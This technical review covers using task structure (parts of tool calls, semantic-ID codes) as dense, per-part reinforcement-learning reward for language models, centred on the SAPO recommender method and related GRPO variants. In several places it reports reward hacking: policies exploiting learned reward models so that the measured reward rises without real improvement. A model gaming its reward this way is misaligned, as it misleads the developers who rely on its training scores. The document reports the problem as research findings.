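# Using the structure of a task as a source of dense reward, without a learned reward model

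## Sparse rewards, credit assignment and the idea of rewarding parts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, a checker scores it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text and imitate examples. It suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as arithmetic with a known result, programs with tests, and database queries with a known output.

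Many of these answers have parts. A call to a weather service names a tool, a city and a date. A shop's recommender may identify a product by a short sequence of codes, starting with the broad category and then making finer distinctions. The usual score is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 if anything is wrong. The alternative is to check each part against a reference answer and train on those scores too.

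### From score to update

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability distribution over outputs to each prompt. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy, and an *outcome reward* is a single score for the finished rollout. Policy-gradient methods, which are the most common for this kind of training, subtract a baseline from the reward to get the rollout's *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the probability of that rollout's tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time), and a negative advantage lowers it.

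How much training changes an output's probability also depends on how likely the output already is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified policy, the push on an output equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability. An excellent answer that the policy almost never writes therefore hardly becomes more likely, even if the gradient has no sampling noise.

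The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization, the older standard method, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops that network. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts, scores them as r₁ to r_G, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

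$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of rollout *i* receives the same advantage. The full objective also limits the size of each update and often penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither term indicates which answers are good. Only differences in reward within the group do that, which is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model of that name, used 16.

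GRPO removes the value network, which predicts the reward, but leaves open where the reward comes from. It can still come from a *learned reward model*, a separate network trained to score outputs or steps, as it did in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Groups with no training signal

If one of four rollouts for a prompt is right under an all-or-nothing reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the update pushes the policy toward the right answer and away from the wrong ones.

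If all four answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and so is every difference from it. The standard deviation is also 0, so the quotient is formally undefined, and the prompt contributes no gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent. A group of four right answers also contributes no gradient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof that, under a binary reward, only groups with both successes and failures have nonzero advantages.

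On hard prompts, all the rollouts in a group usually fail, so the group provides no training signal. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^G. With 16 rollouts, this happens in 85 percent of groups at a success rate of 1 percent, and in 19 percent at a success rate of 10 percent. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), which calls the prompts with almost no success the "dead zone", reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of a hard problem set within 16 attempts per problem.

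One remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until its batch holds only prompts with mixed results. Adding this step last, on top of four other changes, raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Filtering keeps the batch full, but the policy still learns nothing from the prompts on which every attempt fails.

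Partial credit, a positive reward for an output that is partly right but wrong as a whole, can make use of those prompts. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends imitating examples first, then turning to partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. Suppose a user asks for Friday's weather in Oslo, and none of four rollouts produces the right call.

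| Rollout | Tool | City | Date | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Share of parts right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | +1.41 |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The group that gave no training signal now favors the first rollout over the fourth. Groups in which every answer is right still give no signal, because every part is right too. Credit for parts therefore supplies the missing signal only where every answer is wrong, and *DAPO*'s logs show the share of prompts with all-correct answers rising steadily during training.

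### Outcome supervision, process supervision and learned judges

A group with both successful and failed rollouts still gives coarse information. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout. If a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, all ten are penalized. Working out which tokens or steps deserve credit or blame is the problem of *credit assignment*. Researchers first tackled it in mathematics, by moving from outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, to process supervision, which gives feedback on each intermediate step.

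Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, on grade-school word problems. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5 percent for a model trained only on whether its answers were right and 22.3 percent for one trained to imitate human solutions. Errors in reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4 percent contained a wrong step in the best system that had neither imitated worked solutions nor used a learned model as its training reward, compared with 3.8 percent in a system whose reward followed the steps. These rates are noisy, and the 12.4 percent could be anything from 2.1 to 22.8 percent, depending on whether one rater or both had to object.

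To reward steps, Uesato and colleagues needed a *process reward model*, a network trained to predict whether a solution is correct so far. They had no reliable way to judge intermediate steps with a program, so for training data they had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 sample solutions.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, faced the same obstacle on harder competition problems and paid for about 800,000 step labels. Their process reward model, used to pick the best of many sampled solutions, reached a correct answer on 78.2 percent of the test problems. When picking among 100 samples on recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 for a majority vote. They attribute the advantage to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error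 somewhere, so labelling a whole solution wrong adds little information, whereas step labels show where the first error occurs. The large process and outcome models were trained on different data, but the process model also did better in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions. The study doesn't show how a policy behaves when trained on such a reward, because the researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions.

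*DeepSeek-R1* used no learned reward model for its reasoning tasks, either to score outcomes or to score steps. It argues that policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. This exploitation is called *reward hacking*, where the measured reward rises but performance on the intended task does not improve. Trained only with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format, the first-stage model improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024. A sparse outcome reward can therefore improve a policy greatly, provided that the policy sometimes succeeds at the start.

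The labels are also hard to produce. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between human labels, which are accurate but scarce, and automated labels, which scale better but are less faithful. A common automated method samples continuations from each step to check whether they reach the right answer, which takes a lot of computation.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compares two process reward models with the same architecture, trained on the same solutions. One learned from human step labels, the other from a language model's own probabilities that each step is correct. When the human-labelled version was the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the label-free version, training finished on both mathematics models with no sign of reward hacking, and the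 smaller model scored about four points higher on average than it did with a plain answer check. On a general-purpose model, though, the policy eventually exploited both reward models. Learned step rewards have become cheaper and somewhat more robust, but they can still fail partway through training.

### Structure in place of a learned judge

Both early studies hired people because a step of mathematical prose has no reference answer to compare it with, whereas a product code or the city in a weather request does. *SAPO* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this difference. It trains a recommender that names each product by a *semantic ID*, a short sequence of codes running from broad to fine, and rewards each code separately. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to any generation task that breaks down naturally into a hierarchy, where "the hierarchy itself can serve as a fundamental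 source of per-step supervision" without a learned reward model. Its three examples are a *codebook* (the set of codes available at one level of a semantic ID), a tool-call *schema* (a declaration of the fields a call must have and the type of each), and a structured answer format.

Their experiments cover only the first, on three categories of Amazon products. The use of tool calls and answer formats is only a suggestion, and evidence for it has to come from other researchers' experiments.

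Even without a learned reward model, the comparison needs a correct reference answer. Zheng and colleagues say their method does not yet handle cases with several acceptable next products or noisy records of what customers wanted. The comparison also needs a parser that can find the parts. Because formulas and fractions were hard to parse, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its problems so that every answer was an integer. Program code needs a compiler and a set of tests. Someone also has to choose the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* gives correctness and format equal weight, while SAPO has one coefficient for a matching code and another for a well-formed output.

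Each of these can be wrong. Shang and colleagues class rule-based rewards as imperfect proxies because parsers misread answers and test suites are never complete. The structure may also be learned. In SAPO, a neural network sorts the products into codes before training starts. The network never scores an output, but its codes determine which outputs count as partly right. These methods remove only the trained judge, along with the cost of its labels and the errors a policy could exploit in it. Developers still use a trained judge where no reference exists. The later stages of *DeepSeek-R1* score helpfulness and safety with learned models, and the report warns that longer training against the preference-based reward may lead to reward hacking.

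### How dense the reward is, and which tokens receive it

Scoring parts changes the density of the reward, meaning how much of the output receives its own score. It does not by itself determine placement, meaning which tokens each score acts on. In the weather example, when the reward is the share of correct parts, the first rollout has an advantage of +1.41. GRPO applies this advantage to every token, including those of the wrong date, so the update makes the mistake more likely along with the two correct parts. In the second rollout, the correct tool name receives no credit.

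Zheng and colleagues object to adding up the matching codes because, although the sum is denser than an exact-match reward, GRPO turns it back into one number for the whole response. They instead compute an advantage for each part by comparing the rollouts on that part alone. In the example, the tool name would then get +0.58 in the first three rollouts and −1.73 in the fourth. The city would get +1.73 in the first and −0.58 in the others. The date would get zero in all four, since every rollout got it wrong. The wrong date is no longer rewarded for the correct parts around it, but the policy has still learned nothing about dates.

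Comparing each part separately also provides a training signal when the total rewards in a group tie. If two rollouts have the right city and the wrong date, and two have the reverse, all four totals are equal, so comparing totals produces no update. When the fields are compared separately, the rollouts differ on both, so each field produces an update.

Rewards for the parts of an answer can be assigned in more than one way. When *DeepSeekMath* used a process reward model with GRPO, it gave each token the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones, so the reward for an early choice also depended on what followed. SAPO rewards each code only for its own match. A late mistake therefore doesn't count against a correct beginning, but an early code gets no credit for making later ones easier to find.

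Denser rewards can also hold a policy back. Shang and colleagues found that rewarding partly correct outputs can do this when the policy is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Training reinforces an output more strongly the more probable it is, so the policy can shift toward a common, partly correct answer before the rare correct one has had any effect.

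## Item codes in recommendation: one reward for each level

Online shops and streaming services use recommender systems to predict which item a customer will choose next. A *generative recommender* does this with a language model, which reads the customer's recent items and writes an identifier for the next one. Giving every item its own token would make the vocabulary very large, so these models identify each item by a semantic ID, a short sequence with one code from each of several codebooks. Three codebooks of 256 codes each add only 768 tokens to the vocabulary and can identify about 16.8 million items.

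SAPO (step-aligned policy optimization) rewards each code in an item's ID separately. How sensible this is depends on what each code means, which depends on how the codes are assigned.

### From an item to three codes

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) brought semantic IDs into generative recommendation. In their method, a neural network called a text encoder turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Items with similar descriptions get similar embeddings. A second network compresses the embedding, and a procedure called *residual quantization* converts the result into codes.

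Each code stands for a point in the space of compressed embeddings. The procedure picks the first-level code whose point lies nearest to the item, then subtracts that point from the item's position. The remainder, or *residual*, is whatever the first code missed. The second code is the one nearest to this residual. After another subtraction, the third code approximates what is still left. If *z* is the compressed embedding and e_j^(k) is the point for code *j* at level *k*, the steps are:

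$$r_1 = z, \qquad c_k = \arg\min_j \lVert r_k - e^{(k)}_j \rVert, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - e^{(k)}_{c_k}$$

The semantic ID is (c₁, c₂, c₃), and the three chosen points add up to an approximation of *z*. Training adjusts the codebooks and the compressing network so that a decoder can rebuild the original embedding from the sum.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, but one is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first codebook holds the points 0, 30, 60 and 90, the second holds −8, 0 and 8, and the third holds −1, 0 and 1.

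| Item's position | Level 1 | Left over | Level 2 | Left over | Level 3 | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 30 (code 2) | 7 | 8 (code 3) | −1 | −1 (code 1) | (2, 3, 1) |
| 29 | 30 (code 2) | −1 | 0 (code 2) | −1 | −1 (code 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| 67 | 60 (code 3) | 7 | 8 (code 3) | −1 | −1 (code 1) | (3, 3, 1) |

The items at 37 and 29 share their first code and are 8 apart, while the items at 37 and 67 share their last two codes and are 30 apart. Code 3 at the second level means "about 8 above the first point", so it can't locate an item until the first point is known. Shukla, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *HASTE* that a wrong early code changes the residual that every later code has to refine, whereas a wrong last code spoils only the last refinement.

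Measurements on real products also show that a longer correct beginning means a closer item, on average. In *Not All Branches Are Equal*, Hadad, Roitman and Shapira (2026) gave Amazon beauty products four-code IDs and compared the embeddings of pairs of items by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The average similarity was 0.554 for random pairs, 0.758 for pairs that shared only the first code, 0.874 for pairs that shared the first two, and 0.920 for pairs that shared the first three.

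Different items can end up with the same three codes. Rajput and colleagues add a fourth code to tell them apart, while Zheng and colleagues train the quantizer until every item has its own three-code ID. In their catalogs, the first level uses only 48 to 88 of its 256 codes, and the other two levels use all 256. The first code therefore picks one of a few dozen broad groups, and the policy can get it right far more often than the other two.

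### How SAPO assigns credit

SAPO's closest relative is SIDReasoner, a system that He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation*, trained in three stages. The first teaches a language model the new code tokens, the second teaches it to write out its reasoning before recommending, and the third applies GRPO. The reward in the third stage already gives partial credit. If an ID has L codes and the first m of them are right, the rollout scores

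$$R = \frac{1}{2^{L-m}}$$

With three codes, the reward is 1/8 if the first code is wrong, 1/4 if the first is right but the second is wrong, 1/2 if only the third is wrong, and 1 for the right item. Each rollout gets a single reward, so GRPO applies the same advantage to the entire response. SAPO keeps the three stages but changes which parts of the response get the credit.

Its policy writes three *thinking blocks*, which are passages of reasoning text, and then the three codes. For the purpose of credit, SAPO pairs the first block with the first code, the second with the second and the third with the third. Each pair is a *step*. The reward for step *k* of rollout *i* is

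$$r_{i,k} = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{code } k \text{ matches}] + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[k = 3] \cdot b_i$$

where the bold **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The format bonus b_i is 1 if the response has exactly three thinking blocks and ends in a valid ID. Zheng and colleagues set α to 1.0 and β to 0.2. During sampling, their decoder allows only codes that lead to an item in the catalog, so the bonus in practice depends on the number of blocks. A response with the wrong number also gets no credit for matching codes.

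SAPO then compares the rollouts in a group one level at a time and divides each result by the number of tokens in the step:

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\text{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}, \qquad \tilde{A}_{i,k} = \frac{\hat{A}_{i,k}}{\text{length of step } k}$$

Every token in the step, including the code itself, receives the second quantity. The rest of the update is the usual GRPO objective, which limits the size of each change.

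One of Zheng and colleagues' test customers went on to buy a filter funnel with the ID (94, 93, 57). After plain GRPO training, the policy recommended (94, 93, 171), a generic glass funnel. The table groups that near miss with three invented, well-formed rollouts and compares the advantages from an exact-match reward, from SIDReasoner's score and from SAPO before the division by length.

| Rollout | Exact match | SIDReasoner's score | Its advantage, all tokens | SAPO, level 1 | SAPO, level 2 | SAPO, level 3 |
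|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (94, 93, 171) | 0 | 1/2 | +1.61 | +0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
| (94, 12, 40) | 0 | 1/4 | −0.23 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| (94, 30, 8) | 0 | 1/4 | −0.23 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| (15, 103, 53) | 0 | 1/8 | −1.15 | −1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

At level 1, the three matches get +0.58 each and the miss gets −1.73. Some implementations divide by G − 1 when they compute the standard deviation, as *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Di and colleagues, 2026) does. This would give +0.50 and −1.50 instead.

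The exact-match reward produces no update from this group. SIDReasoner's score does, but it makes the wrong code 171 more likely along with the two correct codes before it, and it makes the correct code 94 slightly less likely in the middle two rollouts. SAPO makes 94 more likely wherever it appears and applies no update to 171. The policy learns nothing about code 57 from this group because no rollout contains it.

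The same reasoning holds for any group in which some rollouts name the right item and others don't. Each failure misses at least one level, and at that level the group contains both a match and a miss. SAPO therefore gets a training signal from every group that provides one under an exact-match reward, and also from groups in which all the rollouts fail at different points. Such groups are common. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar recommender, without reasoning text, on two of the product categories that Zheng and colleagues used. When reinforcement learning began, the 16 candidates included the right item for only 37 percent of the office-supply prompts and 42 percent of the industrial ones. Those candidates were all different, whereas independent samples can repeat and so would probably include the right item less often.

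Dividing a step's advantage by its length keeps the step's total the same however long its reasoning is. In a step of 99 reasoning tokens and one code, each token receives a hundredth of the advantage. Plain GRPO gives every token the full advantage, so a long response gets a larger share of the update than a short one. Zheng and colleagues attribute to this the growing response lengths they saw under plain GRPO.

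When no rollout in a group gets the third code right, only the format bonus varies at the last level, and dividing by the standard deviation gives this small bonus advantages as large as a bigger reward would produce. With three well-formed responses and one malformed one, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. Training then makes three wrong final codes more likely because the responses containing them had the right number of blocks.

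The pairing of blocks with codes is also a convention. The policy writes all three blocks before any code, so the first code depends on the third block as much as on the first. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say the pairing is only for assigning credit. In their printed examples, the blocks rarely match the levels. The first tends to review the customer's history, and the last draws a general conclusion. A good observation in the first block may thus lead to the right third code and receive no credit for it. Zhu and colleagues object more broadly that a reward on item codes can become finer only within the codes and does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

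The extra computation is small. Calculating rewards and advantages took 1.13 seconds instead of 0.59, in a training step of about 85 seconds.

### Results on three Amazon catalogs

Zheng and colleagues tested SAPO on Amazon reviews in three categories, using a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and 16 rollouts per prompt. For each customer, they held back the last item and asked the model to predict it from the earlier ones. *Recall@5* is the share of customers whose held-back item appears among the top five recommendations. *NDCG@10* is based on the top ten, and is higher when the held-back item ranks closer to first.

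| Category | Items | Test customers | Recall@5, SIDReasoner | Recall@5, SAPO | NDCG@10, SIDReasoner | NDCG@10, SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office Products | 3,459 | 4,866 | 0.1381 | 0.1362 | 0.1197 | 0.1245 |
| Video Games | 3,858 | 6,142 | 0.0578 | 0.0620 | 0.0487 | 0.0529 |
| Industrial and Scientific | 3,686 | 4,533 | 0.1109 | 0.1176 | 0.1010 | 0.1012 |

SAPO had the best NDCG of the twelve systems in every category, at both five and ten recommendations, and its recall always ranked first or second. The margins are small. Compared with SIDReasoner, SAPO's top five included the right item for about 26 more customers in Video Games, 30 more in Industrial and Scientific, and 9 fewer in Office Products. If each system had faced a separate sample of customers, sampling alone would give these differences standard errors of about 26, 30 and 34. Both systems faced the same customers,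 so the comparison is somewhat more precise.

Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty, because runs with different seeds sample different rollouts and end with different policies. Zheng and colleagues give one number per setting and report neither repeated runs nor error bars. Chen and colleagues averaged three seeds for their main results on the office and industrial catalogs.

SAPO's advantage in Video Games also depends on which measurement of its main competitor, SIDReasoner, is right. Zheng and colleagues tested the checkpoint that SIDReasoner's developers released and measured a Recall@5 of 0.0578, below SAPO's 0.0620. The developers, He and colleagues, report 0.0710, and their other three Video Games scores also exceed SAPO's. The two papers list the same numbers of items and test customers, and five other baselines have identical scores in both, so the figures should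 be comparable. In the other two categories, the two sets of SIDReasoner scores agree closely or exactly. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the gap in Video Games.

### Which component made the difference

The experiments in the SAPO paper avoid this problem because all variants start from the same model and differ only in the reinforcement learning stage. The table gives Recall@5.

| Training | Office Products | Video Games | Industrial and Scientific |
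|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.1143 | 0.0577 | 0.1032 |
| Plain GRPO, exact-match reward | 0.1235 | 0.0290 | 0.1032 |
| SAPO with exact-match instead of level rewards | 0.1268 | 0.0591 | 0.1149 |
| SAPO with one advantage per rollout | 0.1229 | 0.0625 | 0.1171 |
| Full SAPO | 0.1362 | 0.0620 | 0.1176 |

Plain GRPO halved the Video Games model's recall, from 0.0577 to 0.0290. The reward collapsed or oscillated during training, and the policy drifted quickly away from the reference model. In one example from the paper, the policy repeats the same paragraph about a games console in two thinking blocks and then recommends a storage case for game cards. All the SAPO variants avoided these problems.

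Separate advantages for each level made a clear difference only in Office Products, where they raised Recall@5 from 0.1229 to 0.1362, a gain of about 65 customers. In Industrial and Scientific the gain was about two customers, and in Video Games a single advantage did better by about three. The denser reward also didn't help by itself in Office Products, where the model scored 0.1229 with level matches folded into a single advantage, compared with 0.1235 for plain GRPO. That fits Zheng and colleagues' argument that a richer total reward is of little use if the update doesn't credit the specific codes that earned it. But the effect appeared in only one of three categories, on a single run.

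The variant with exact-match rewards gives all three levels of a rollout the same reward for naming the right item, so their advantages are also the same, apart from the format bonus. It differs from plain GRPO mainly in dividing by step length. Yet it raised the Video Games score from 0.0290 to 0.0591, close to full SAPO's 0.0620, and closed about four fifths of the gap between plain GRPO and full SAPO in Industrial and Scientific. In these two categories, most of SAPO's benefit over plain GRPO came without any credit for partly correct items. In Office Products, the same change closed only about a quarter of the gap.

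The training curves suggest the same thing. In Industrial and Scientific, the gradients exploded under plain GRPO but remained stable in both partial variants, which share the length division. The division also shrinks the part of the update that comes from the reward. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps its usual size, it becomes relatively stronger, which could account for some of the stability. The paper doesn't test level rewards and level advantages without the length division, which would show how much the level credit contributes on its own.

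### When level credit changes the best answer

Replacing one reward with another raises the question of whether the best policy stays the same. Zheng and colleagues prove that it does, under a condition. Let J_out be the probability that the policy names the right item, and J_match the expected total of its level rewards, leaving out the format bonus:

$$J_{\text{out}} = \Pr(\text{all three codes match}), \qquad J_{\text{match}} = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{3} \Pr(\text{code } k \text{ matches})$$

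They prove that if some available policy names the right item with certainty for every training prompt, exactly the same policies maximize J_out and J_match. J_out can't exceed 1, and J_match can't exceed 3α. A policy reaches either bound only by always naming the right item, because matching all three codes means naming the right item.

Mathematics problems can meet this condition because each has an answer that a good enough solver will find. Most purchases can't, because the policy's only input is the customer's history, and two customers with the same history often buy different things next. A large model could meet the condition on a training set without repeated histories by memorizing every purchase, but that wouldn't show that the condition holds for new customers. In SAPO's tests, the right item was missing from the top ten for more than 83 percent of customers in every category.

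Zheng and colleagues observe that when no policy is always right, J_match still adds up the chances of matching each level, and they call it an "aligned refinement" of exact match. But the two can disagree about which item to recommend. In an example made up for this report, a catalog holds three items with two-code IDs. After a certain history, the next item is (1, 1) with probability 0.4, (2, 2) with probability 0.3 and (2, 3) with probability 0.3.

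| Recommendation | Chance of the right item | Chance that code 1 matches | Chance that code 2 matches | Sum of level matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (2, 2) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| (2, 3) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Under an exact-match reward, (1, 1) has the highest expected reward. Under the sum of level matches, (2, 2) and (2, 3) do, because their more popular first code outweighs the smaller chance of matching the exact item. A policy that maximizes the sum therefore picks the correct item 30 percent of the time instead of 40.

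Weighting the levels differently can restore the original choice. With weights w₁ and w₂, the first item scores 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂ and the second scores 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂, so the first is ahead only when w₂ is more than twice w₁. With weights of 1 and 3, for example, the scores are 1.6 and 1.5. SIDReasoner's reward doubles with each correct code, which makes the second level count exactly twice as much as the first, and both items score 0.55. The factor of two depends on the probabilities in this example. If (1, 1) had a smaller lead over (2, 2), the second level would need a larger weight.

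Raising α at one level would not apply this remedy in SAPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant factor. α therefore has no effect at the first two levels, and at the third it matters only relative to the format bonus. A developer would have to weight the advantages after that division. Even then, the first code would receive only the level-1 advantage, which favors code 2 by 0.6 to 0.4. The heavier second level could influence that code only indirectly, for instance through the second thinking block, which the policy writes before any code.

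Such reversals require a popular group whose purchases are spread over many items and a smaller group with one clear favorite. It is unknown how often they occur in real catalogs. In a similar-looking failure published for SAPO, a customer bought yellow and orange highlighters and then chose file folders. The policy trained with plain GRPO predicted the folders, while SAPO's policy recommended pink highlighters, which share their first code with the earlier purchases. Zheng and colleagues attribute the error to too much reliance on continuity, but a single case can't show whether level credit caused it. A reversal does less harm in a shop that displays ten recommendations, which has room for both (1, 1) and (2, 2), than in a system that shows a single item.

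### Credit for a right code after a wrong one

SAPO checks each position independently, so a correct second code earns its reward even if the first code is wrong. In the one-dimensional example of residual quantization, if the correct item is the one at 37, a recommender would get credit at two of the three levels for naming the item at 67. It would get the same credit for naming an item with the ID (2, 3, 2), which lies at about 38.

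Hadad and colleagues measured how informative such matches are by comparing pairs of beauty products. Pairs that shared only the first of four codes had an average similarity of 0.740. Pairs that shared the last three codes but not the first averaged 0.582, barely above the 0.570 of random pairs. Three correct codes after a wrong first one were therefore almost no evidence that the products were alike. *PaletteID* (2026), a study of click prediction, tested the later levels separately. Second-level codes that recurred under different first codes were slightly more alike than randomly matched ones, but third-level codes that recurred under different earlier codes were, on average, less alike than the random baseline.

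This credit can also distort the choice of item. Suppose the catalog in the earlier example gains a fourth item, (2, 1), which no customer with this history ever buys next. Its first code matches with probability 0.6 and its second with probability 0.4, for a total of 1.0, which is more than any of the three items that customers do buy. Changing the weights doesn't help, because (2, 1) scores the same as (1, 1) at the second level and higher at the first. If the second code counted only after a correct first code, (2, 1) would score 0.6 and fall to last place. However, (2, 2) and (2, 3) would still lead with 0.9, so this rule doesn't remove the preference for the popular group.

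With 256 codes to choose from, accidental matches at the later levels should be fairly rare, but Zheng and colleagues don't report their frequency. When one occurs, the comparison within the group magnifies its effect. If 15 of 16 rollouts miss the second code and one matches it by accident, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 for its second step, whereas rollouts that match the first code get only +1 for that step when half the group matches it.

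Crediting a correct code after a wrong one still has some merit. The thinking blocks come before all the codes, so a correct second code after a wrong first one may reflect reasoning that pointed to the right product. Rewarding only the codes before the first mistake would discard that information, and the policy would learn nothing about the second code until it got the first one right. Whether the information outweighs the noise has to be tested, and the paper doesn't compare the two rules within SAPO. SIDReasoner and *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) both count only the codes before the first mistake. Shukla and colleagues take a similar approach in supervised training, giving a later code more weight when the model is more confident in the earlier ones.

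### One recorded purchase as the reference

All these rewards compare the output with the one item that a customer happened to choose next, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. They also tested only English-language data, small catalogs and IDs of three codes, so deeper IDs and trees whose branches differ in depth remain untested.

Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a single answer can make a long list of recommendations worse. They trained with GRPO and a reward for hitting the recorded item, then ranked the entire catalog for each test customer. In Office Products, NDCG@10 rose from 11.59 to 12.55 percent, as in other studies, but the share of customers whose item appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.84 to 47.69 percent. The longer list matters more for the many services that pass hundreds of candidates to a second system for final selection.

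They traced the loss to negative advantages. When one of 16 candidates is the recorded purchase, training lowers the probability of the other 15, although these are the model's most plausible suggestions and often the next purchases of customers with similar histories. Removing the negative advantages eliminated the loss but also the gain at the top. Keeping only the negative advantages at least tripled the loss.

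Level credit might reduce this effect, because a plausible alternative often shares its first code with the recorded item, and SAPO rewards that code. However, the alternative still gets a negative advantage at the level where their codes first differ whenever another rollout has the recorded code there. SAPO's evaluation covers only the top ten items, so it would miss a loss further down the list.

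The codes add noise to the reference. Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, compared eight ways of constructing IDs on three Amazon categories. On average, an item's neighbors by ID included only 32.2 percent of its ten nearest neighbors in the original embeddings. When they replaced item descriptions with alternative ones, the embeddings still ranked the right item first in 99.57 percent of cases, but 38.4 percent of the exact IDs changed. A shop that reworded its product pages and rebuilt its codes would therefore change which recommendations count as partly right, even if its products and customers stayed the same.

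## Other training methods that use the item-code tree

Valid item codes form a tree. Each code narrows the choice to a smaller branch, and the last identifies an item. SAPO uses this tree only to score rollouts, so it can't reward a code that no rollout contains.

Rollouts often miss the right item because they must get every code right, and the probabilities multiply. Suppose a policy picks the right first, second and third codes with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, each given that the earlier codes are right. A single rollout then reaches the item 0.6 percent of the time, and a group of 16 includes it 9 percent of the time. If training supplied the first code, 28 percent of groups would include the item, and if it supplied the first two, 97 percent would. Several methods therefore also use the tree to decide where rollouts start or which branches they explore.

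Most of these methods build on *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source framework that trains a recommender on recorded purchases by imitation and then applies GRPO. *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* checked how often the model's 16 best candidates after imitation training included the target item, using two Amazon catalogs. For 42 to 47 percent of the training prompts, none of the 16 had the right first code. For another 19 to 26 percent, at least one candidate had the right first code, but none was the right item. Partial credit for correct initial codes can provide a signal for this second group, but not for the first, where no candidate would earn any.

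### Completing rollouts where they leave the path

The same paper, by Yu, Li and colleagues at Meta and Pennsylvania State University, proposes DASO. For each prompt, DASO samples 16 rollouts and counts how many codes each gets right before its first mistake. If no rollout produces the right item, DASO replaces up to nine of them with *guided completions*, which start with the first few target codes and have the policy generate the rest. Otherwise, it leaves the group unchanged.

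If the rollouts get d̄ of M codes right on average, the number of completions is

$$B = \left\lceil 9\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{M}\right)\right\rceil$$

DASO divides the completions among the levels in proportion to how many rollouts left the target's path at each level. Suppose each ID has three codes, and 8 of the 16 rollouts miss the first code, 6 get only the first right, and 2 get only the first two right. The rollouts average 0.625 correct codes, which gives 8 completions.

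| Level where rollouts leave the path | Rollouts | Completions | Codes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | the first |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | the first two |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | all three |

The completions replace the eight rollouts that missed the first code. Each response in the new group then earns

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right item}] + 0.3\,R_{\text{rank}} + \frac{m}{M}$$

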